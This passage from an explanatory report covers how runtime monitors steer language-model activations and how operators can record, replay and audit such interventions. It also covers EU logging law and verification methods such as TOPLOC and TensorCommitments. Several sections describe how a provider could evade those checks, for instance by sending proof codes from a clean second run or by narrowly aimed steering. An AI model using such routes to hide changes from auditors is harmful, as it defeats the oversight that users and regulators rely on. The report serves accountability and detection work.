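Anthropic's later documents describe visible safeguards. The summary and introduction of the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated September 1, list biology and cybersecurity as the main restricted areas and do not mention hidden limits. They also report some progress on false positives, a drawback of visible safeguards. The cybersecurity safeguards produce fewer of them than Fable 5's did at launch, but are still more likely to trigger than Claude Opus 5's. They still block some harmless requests because Anthropic wanted a wider safety margin.

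Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 9, 2026) again attributes Fable's suitability for all users to its cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Organisations with a beneficial use in either field can apply for access to Mythos. This gives users blocked by the safeguards a remedy that a hidden limit could not, because people apply for an exemption only if they know they have been restricted.

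In its June statement, Anthropic committed specifically to making Fable 5's safeguards for frontier model development visible. It also said in general terms that users have a right to see safeguards, without stating which ones. This was less than some reports suggested. The Decoder, for example, wrote that any protective measures would be visible from then on. The statement leaves open whether Anthropic would tell users about a steering vector that it regarded as an improvement to the answer rather than a safeguard.

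## Records that let an intervention be checked afterwards

A user may complain about an answer weeks after receiving it, and the investigator will have only what the operator stored. An ordinary log contains the prompt, the answer, the model version and the time. This log is nearly enough if the model ran unaltered, because the investigator can give the same model the same prompt and see what it writes. If a monitor changed the activations, the model and prompt no longer explain the answer, and the investigator may blame the model for something the monitor did.

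A model's answers may not reveal whether a monitor intervened, because two differently built systems can give identical outputs, as Camargo (2026) proves in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*. Suppose a model gives two possible next words probabilities of 70% and 30%. Software that adds log(0.4/0.7), or −0.56, to the first word's score and log(0.6/0.3), or 0.69, to the second's changes the probabilities to 40% and 60%. A model trained to give 40% and 60% would produce the same text without any added software.

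Camargo's proof covers changes to the final scores, but steering has the same problem. Adding one vector to every token at layer 20 gives the same result as adding it permanently to that layer's constants, so nobody can tell a steered model from an edited one by its answers alone. The paper is theoretical and offers no evidence that any large provider steers its models secretly.

### One record, field by field

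Suppose a user asks for comments on a job application, and a monitor steers against flattery for part of a 600-token answer. An intervention record for this invented case might look like this:

| Field | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| Request and time | Request 48213, 14 October 2026, 09:12 UTC |
| Model and software | Model 4.1, weights hash 9f3c…, server build 212 |
| Probe | Flattery probe 7, hash 02da…, reads layer 15 |
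| Vector | Flattery vector 12, hash 71be…, length 1 |
| Layer and strength | Layer 20, strength −2 |
| Token range | Answer tokens 120 to 310 |
| Gate | Highest score 0.83, threshold 0.80 |
| Sampling | Temperature 0.7, seed 5561 |
| Earlier interventions | None in this conversation |
| Action and notice | Steered and delivered; general notice only |
| Approval | Change 88, safety team, 2 October 2026, with reasons |

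The operator can store each vector once and put only its *hash* in the records. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing a single number in the file changes the code. A name such as "flattery vector 12" isn't enough, because somebody could later replace the file and keep the name. The vector's length also matters, since strength −2 moves the activation ten times as far with a vector of length 10 as with one of length 1.

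Other operations need different fields. For noise, the operator can record the seed and the size of the noise so that the software can regenerate every random number. For patching, the record must include either the inserted activation or enough information to repeat the run it came from.

The last row of the table is easy to leave out. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that technical logs often omit who approved a change, under what conditions and why. An investigator who knows only that the software worked as configured can't tell whether anyone had a good reason for the configuration.

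The operator should also write a short entry when the gate stays closed. Otherwise, a missing record could mean either that the monitor did nothing or that the logging failed.

An operator could alter its own records after a complaint. Camargo proposes signing changes to run-time policies and keeping them in a tamper-evident log. Each entry in such a log can include the hash of the entry before it. If someone changes entry 500, its hash no longer matches the one in entry 501. An operator that sends the latest hash to an auditor every day can't rewrite earlier days' entries without detection, although it could still have entered something false in the first place.

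### Running the answer again

Suppose the user in the example complains that the answer left out some advice around token 450. Steering had stopped at token 310, but the altered keys and values were still in the cache. The investigator therefore can't tell from the record alone whether steering caused the omission, and has to run the answer again.

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for checking whether a provider ran a model as promised, which also suits this task. The investigator gives the model the prompt and the stored answer as one text. The model can process this text in a single prefill pass, often at three to five times the speed of generating it. At each position, the software adds the random numbers from the recorded seed to the token scores and finds the highest total. It then subtracts the total for the token the user received from this highest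 total. A difference of 0 means the replay picked the same token.

In the earlier example with two tokens, steering made the model write B instead of A. The two replays would give these results:

| Replay | Total for A | Total for B | Token picked | Difference from recorded token B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the recorded steering | −0.2 | −0.1 | B | 0 |
| Without steering | −0.2 | −0.4 | A | 0.2 |

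One token is weak evidence, because rounding can also decide between two nearly tied tokens. In tests by Karvonen and colleagues, more than 98% of tokens matched when the provider had run the model correctly. The replay with steering should match about that well if the record is accurate, and a poor match would suggest that the record is wrong or incomplete. If the replay without steering matches equally well, the intervention probably had little effect on the choice of words.

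A weak intervention may be impossible to confirm from one answer. Karvonen and colleagues could detect within 300 tokens that a model's weights had been compressed to four bits, but they needed roughly 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect a cache stored at lower precision. With such small faults, over 95% of tokens often stayed the same. Their main experiments did not include steering, but weak steering would probably cause the same difficulty. An investigator might then be able to show that a steering vector affected a thousand users' answers taken together, but not that it affected any particular answer.

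Replaying the stored text also doesn't show what the user would have received without steering. To find that out, the investigator has to generate new answers from the original prompt with the steering strength set to 0, preferably several, since rounding can change any one of them.

Replay works only if the investigator has the exact text the model processed, including hidden instructions and any tool results. A web search repeated a month later may return different pages. *Exposure Is Not Commitment* (2026), a study of monitors for agents, labels each saved activation by whether it came from the exact text or from a prompt rebuilt from other records. Without this label, a researcher could mistake an effect of the rebuilding for a signal in the model.

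The operator must also keep old models, vectors, probes and serving software for as long as it keeps the records. It can't use a newer probe to find out why an older one opened the gate, because their scores may differ. If the server reused a cache from an earlier steered message, the replay has to start with that message.

### A kilobyte or sixteen megabytes

Storing the activations would avoid some of these problems, but it takes far more space. The model assumed earlier has activations of 8,192 numbers at two bytes each, so one token at one layer takes about 16 KB. The table compares the options for 1,000-token answers, excluding prompts.

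| What the operator stores | One answer | One million answers |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers and settings | About 1 KB | About 1 GB |
| One gate score per token | 2 KB | 2 GB |
| Activation fingerprints, 7.25 bytes per token | 7.25 KB | 7.25 GB |
| Activations at one layer | 16.4 MB | 16.4 TB |
| Activations at all 40 layers | 655 MB | 655 TB |

A 10,000-token prompt would add another 164 MB for each layer.

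The *fingerprints* in the third row come from a second method by Karvonen and colleagues. The software multiplies each activation by a fixed random matrix, which reduces thousands of numbers to a handful. An investigator can repeat the calculation during a replay and measure the distance between the two results. In one of the harder tests, with different graphics processors for the original run and the replay, 7.25 bytes per token were enough to detect the lower-precision cache almost perfectly. An investigator can use a fingerprint to confirm that a replay reproduced the original activation, but can't rebuild the activation from it.

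The amount an operator needs to store also depends on the operation. If steering with strength 2 along v = (0, 1, 0) produced (3, 3, 0), subtracting 2v recovers the original, (3, 1, 0). If ablation produced (3, 0, 0), the investigator also needs the number that was removed, which takes two bytes per token. Patching discards the whole original activation, so the operator has to save it or rely on replay.

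For most interventions, a small record and an occasional fingerprint seem to be enough. For a few serious incidents, the full activations are worth storing before the server overwrites them.

Even small records can contain sensitive information. A score of 0.91 from a suicide-risk probe is a guess about someone's health, and staff can search millions of such scores more easily than they can read millions of conversations. The name of the vector may reveal just as much. Stored activations should have at least the same protection as the conversation, since researchers have trained a model to turn activations into written descriptions. Khatri's probe library removes prompt text by default when it sends logs to an outside address. This is sensible, but it makes replay from those logs impossible.

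An operator could instead delete the text after a short period and keep only its hash. A user who complains would supply a saved copy of the conversation, and the operator would check it against the hash before replaying it. Someone with access to the log could guess a short message by hashing likely ones until a hash matched. To prevent this, the operator can add a long random number to the text before hashing it, give the number to the user and delete its own copy. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) uses 256-bit random numbers in a similar way to protect the data behind proofs of a model's computation.

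This arrangement would protect users well, but it would prevent an auditor from replaying a random sample of old conversations. It would also fail for anyone who didn't keep a copy. An operator could keep the full text of conversations for a small sample of users who agree.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires logs for AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. According to the National Law Review, these include systems used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The requirement would normally cover an employer's tool for ranking job applicants, but probably not a chatbot that comments on a user's own application.

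Three articles set out the main duties. A *provider* is broadly the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, and a *deployer* is an organisation that uses it professionally.

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider, in designing the system | The system can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control, generally for at least six months |
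| 26 | Deployer | Monitor the system and keep the logs under its control, generally for at least six months |

The text on the European Commission's *Article 12* page requires records of events relevant to three purposes: identifying risks or substantial modifications, monitoring after the system goes on the market, and monitoring by the deployer. None of the three mentions activations, steering or any other change to a model's internal computation. The text lists minimum contents for the records, such as the times of use and the people who verified the results, only for remote biometric identification.

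A live intervention could still count as a relevant event. If a gate opens because a probe has detected danger, that helps identify a situation that may present a risk. This reading seems reasonable, but a provider could argue that a log of prompts, answers and errors is enough. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that such logs are insufficient for high-risk work shared between people and AI. But the paper is concerned with failures of delegation and human oversight, so it only indirectly supports recording changes to activations.

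These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, kept the wording of all three articles but postponed their start date from 2 August 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed above, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The Omnibus doesn't say whether adding a steering vector would be a significant change.

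The Omnibus also lets the EU's AI Office order a company to explain an AI system the office supervises and to keep whatever data the office needs to assess compliance with the Act. This power could reach beyond high-risk systems, because the office supervises many systems whose developer also built the underlying general-purpose model, which would include many chatbots. An order could preserve existing intervention records but could not recover data the company never stored.

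Data protection law also applies to all these logs. The Omnibus states this explicitly for personal data processed under the Act, so a duty to keep logs doesn't entitle an operator to store every user's activations for six months.

### Can outsiders detect steering?

All the records described so far come from the operator. Researchers have also developed ways for customers to check that a provider ran the advertised model, mainly to catch companies that save money by substituting a smaller or compressed one. Whether these methods would detect steering depends on what the customer can compare.

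A customer who can only send prompts has the least information for checking whether a model was steered. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) compares a provider's one-token answers with those from a trusted copy of the model, such as the developer's own service. This might expose a reseller that steers the model, but not a developer that steers its own service, because the trusted copy would contain the same steering.

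*From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of the security of AI services, notes that customers of a closed model can only compare its answers with its earlier ones. A difference would show that something had changed, but the cause might be steering, retraining or new hidden instructions.

Gated steering is harder to catch. If a gate opens in 0.5% of conversations, a tester needs about 600 random conversations for a 95% chance of including at least one steered conversation. At 0.03%, the share of traffic that Anthropic expected its hidden limits on Claude Fable 5 to affect, the tester needs about 10,000. A tester who knows which subject to suspect would need fewer, because they could choose prompts about it.

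When the weights are public, customers can replay a provider's answers on their own copy with the method by Karvonen and colleagues, and strong steering should show up as an unusual number of mismatched tokens. Checking the weights themselves would not reveal steering, because a server can hold exactly the published weights and still steer the model as it runs. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) presents a scanner for models with altered safety training, but excludes attacks that leave the weights unchanged.

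Other methods require the provider to send evidence with each answer. *TOPLOC* (2025) uses a compact code computed from the model's activations, which a verifier with the weights can recompute. In the paper's experiments, this method detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision. Steering would usually change the code. However, a dishonest provider could write the answer with steering, then run the unsteered model over the finished text and send the code from that run. Karvonen and colleagues point out that such codes show only that the model could have processed the text, not that it wrote the answer.

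Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026), in *TensorCommitments*, have the provider commit to the activations at every layer before it learns which parts the verifier will check. Their tests included random noise in the model's layers, and overall the method detected 96.02% of attacks, compared with 82.59% for TOPLOC. The guaranteed chance of detecting a change in one layer is approximately:

chance = p × (1 − (1 − r)ᵏ)

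Here p is the probability that the verifier checks the layer, r is the share of its entries with an error large enough to count, and k is the number of entries checked. If p is 0.3, k is 10 and steering noticeably changes half the entries, the chance of detecting it is about 30%. If steering changes only 100 of 8,192 entries, as the more narrowly aimed methods might, the chance falls to about 3.5%. Techniques that limit collateral changes therefore make steering harder for an outsider to detect. Baser and colleagues add that their commitments don't prove where the activations came from, so activations from a clean second run might pass this check too.

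Song's method is meant for closed models. The provider publishes a commitment to its weights, hidden prompts and settings, then proves that an answer is consistent with them without revealing them. Anyone can check the proof on an ordinary processor, but producing one for a very small model took 450 seconds on a graphics processor.

By default, Song's method accepts an answer if less than half of the computation is wrong, which is strict enough to catch a substituted model. Steering at one layer out of 40 would make only a few percent of the computation wrong, even counting the nearby operations that Song's rules include, so the proof could still pass. A provider might also include the steering in the secret settings from the start, which would make every proof valid.

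*Attestation*, in which protected hardware signs a statement of what it ran, addresses steering most directly. Camargo proposes a statement that includes hashes of the weights, the sampling settings, the serving code and any software that changes activations. An auditor who had approved one steering vector could then tell if the provider switched to another. Song objects that customers would have to trust the chip maker's keys and software instead of the provider's word. Camargo also accepts that attestation can prove only that the declared policy ran, so somebody with access to the vector and its test results would still have to judge whether the operator should use it.
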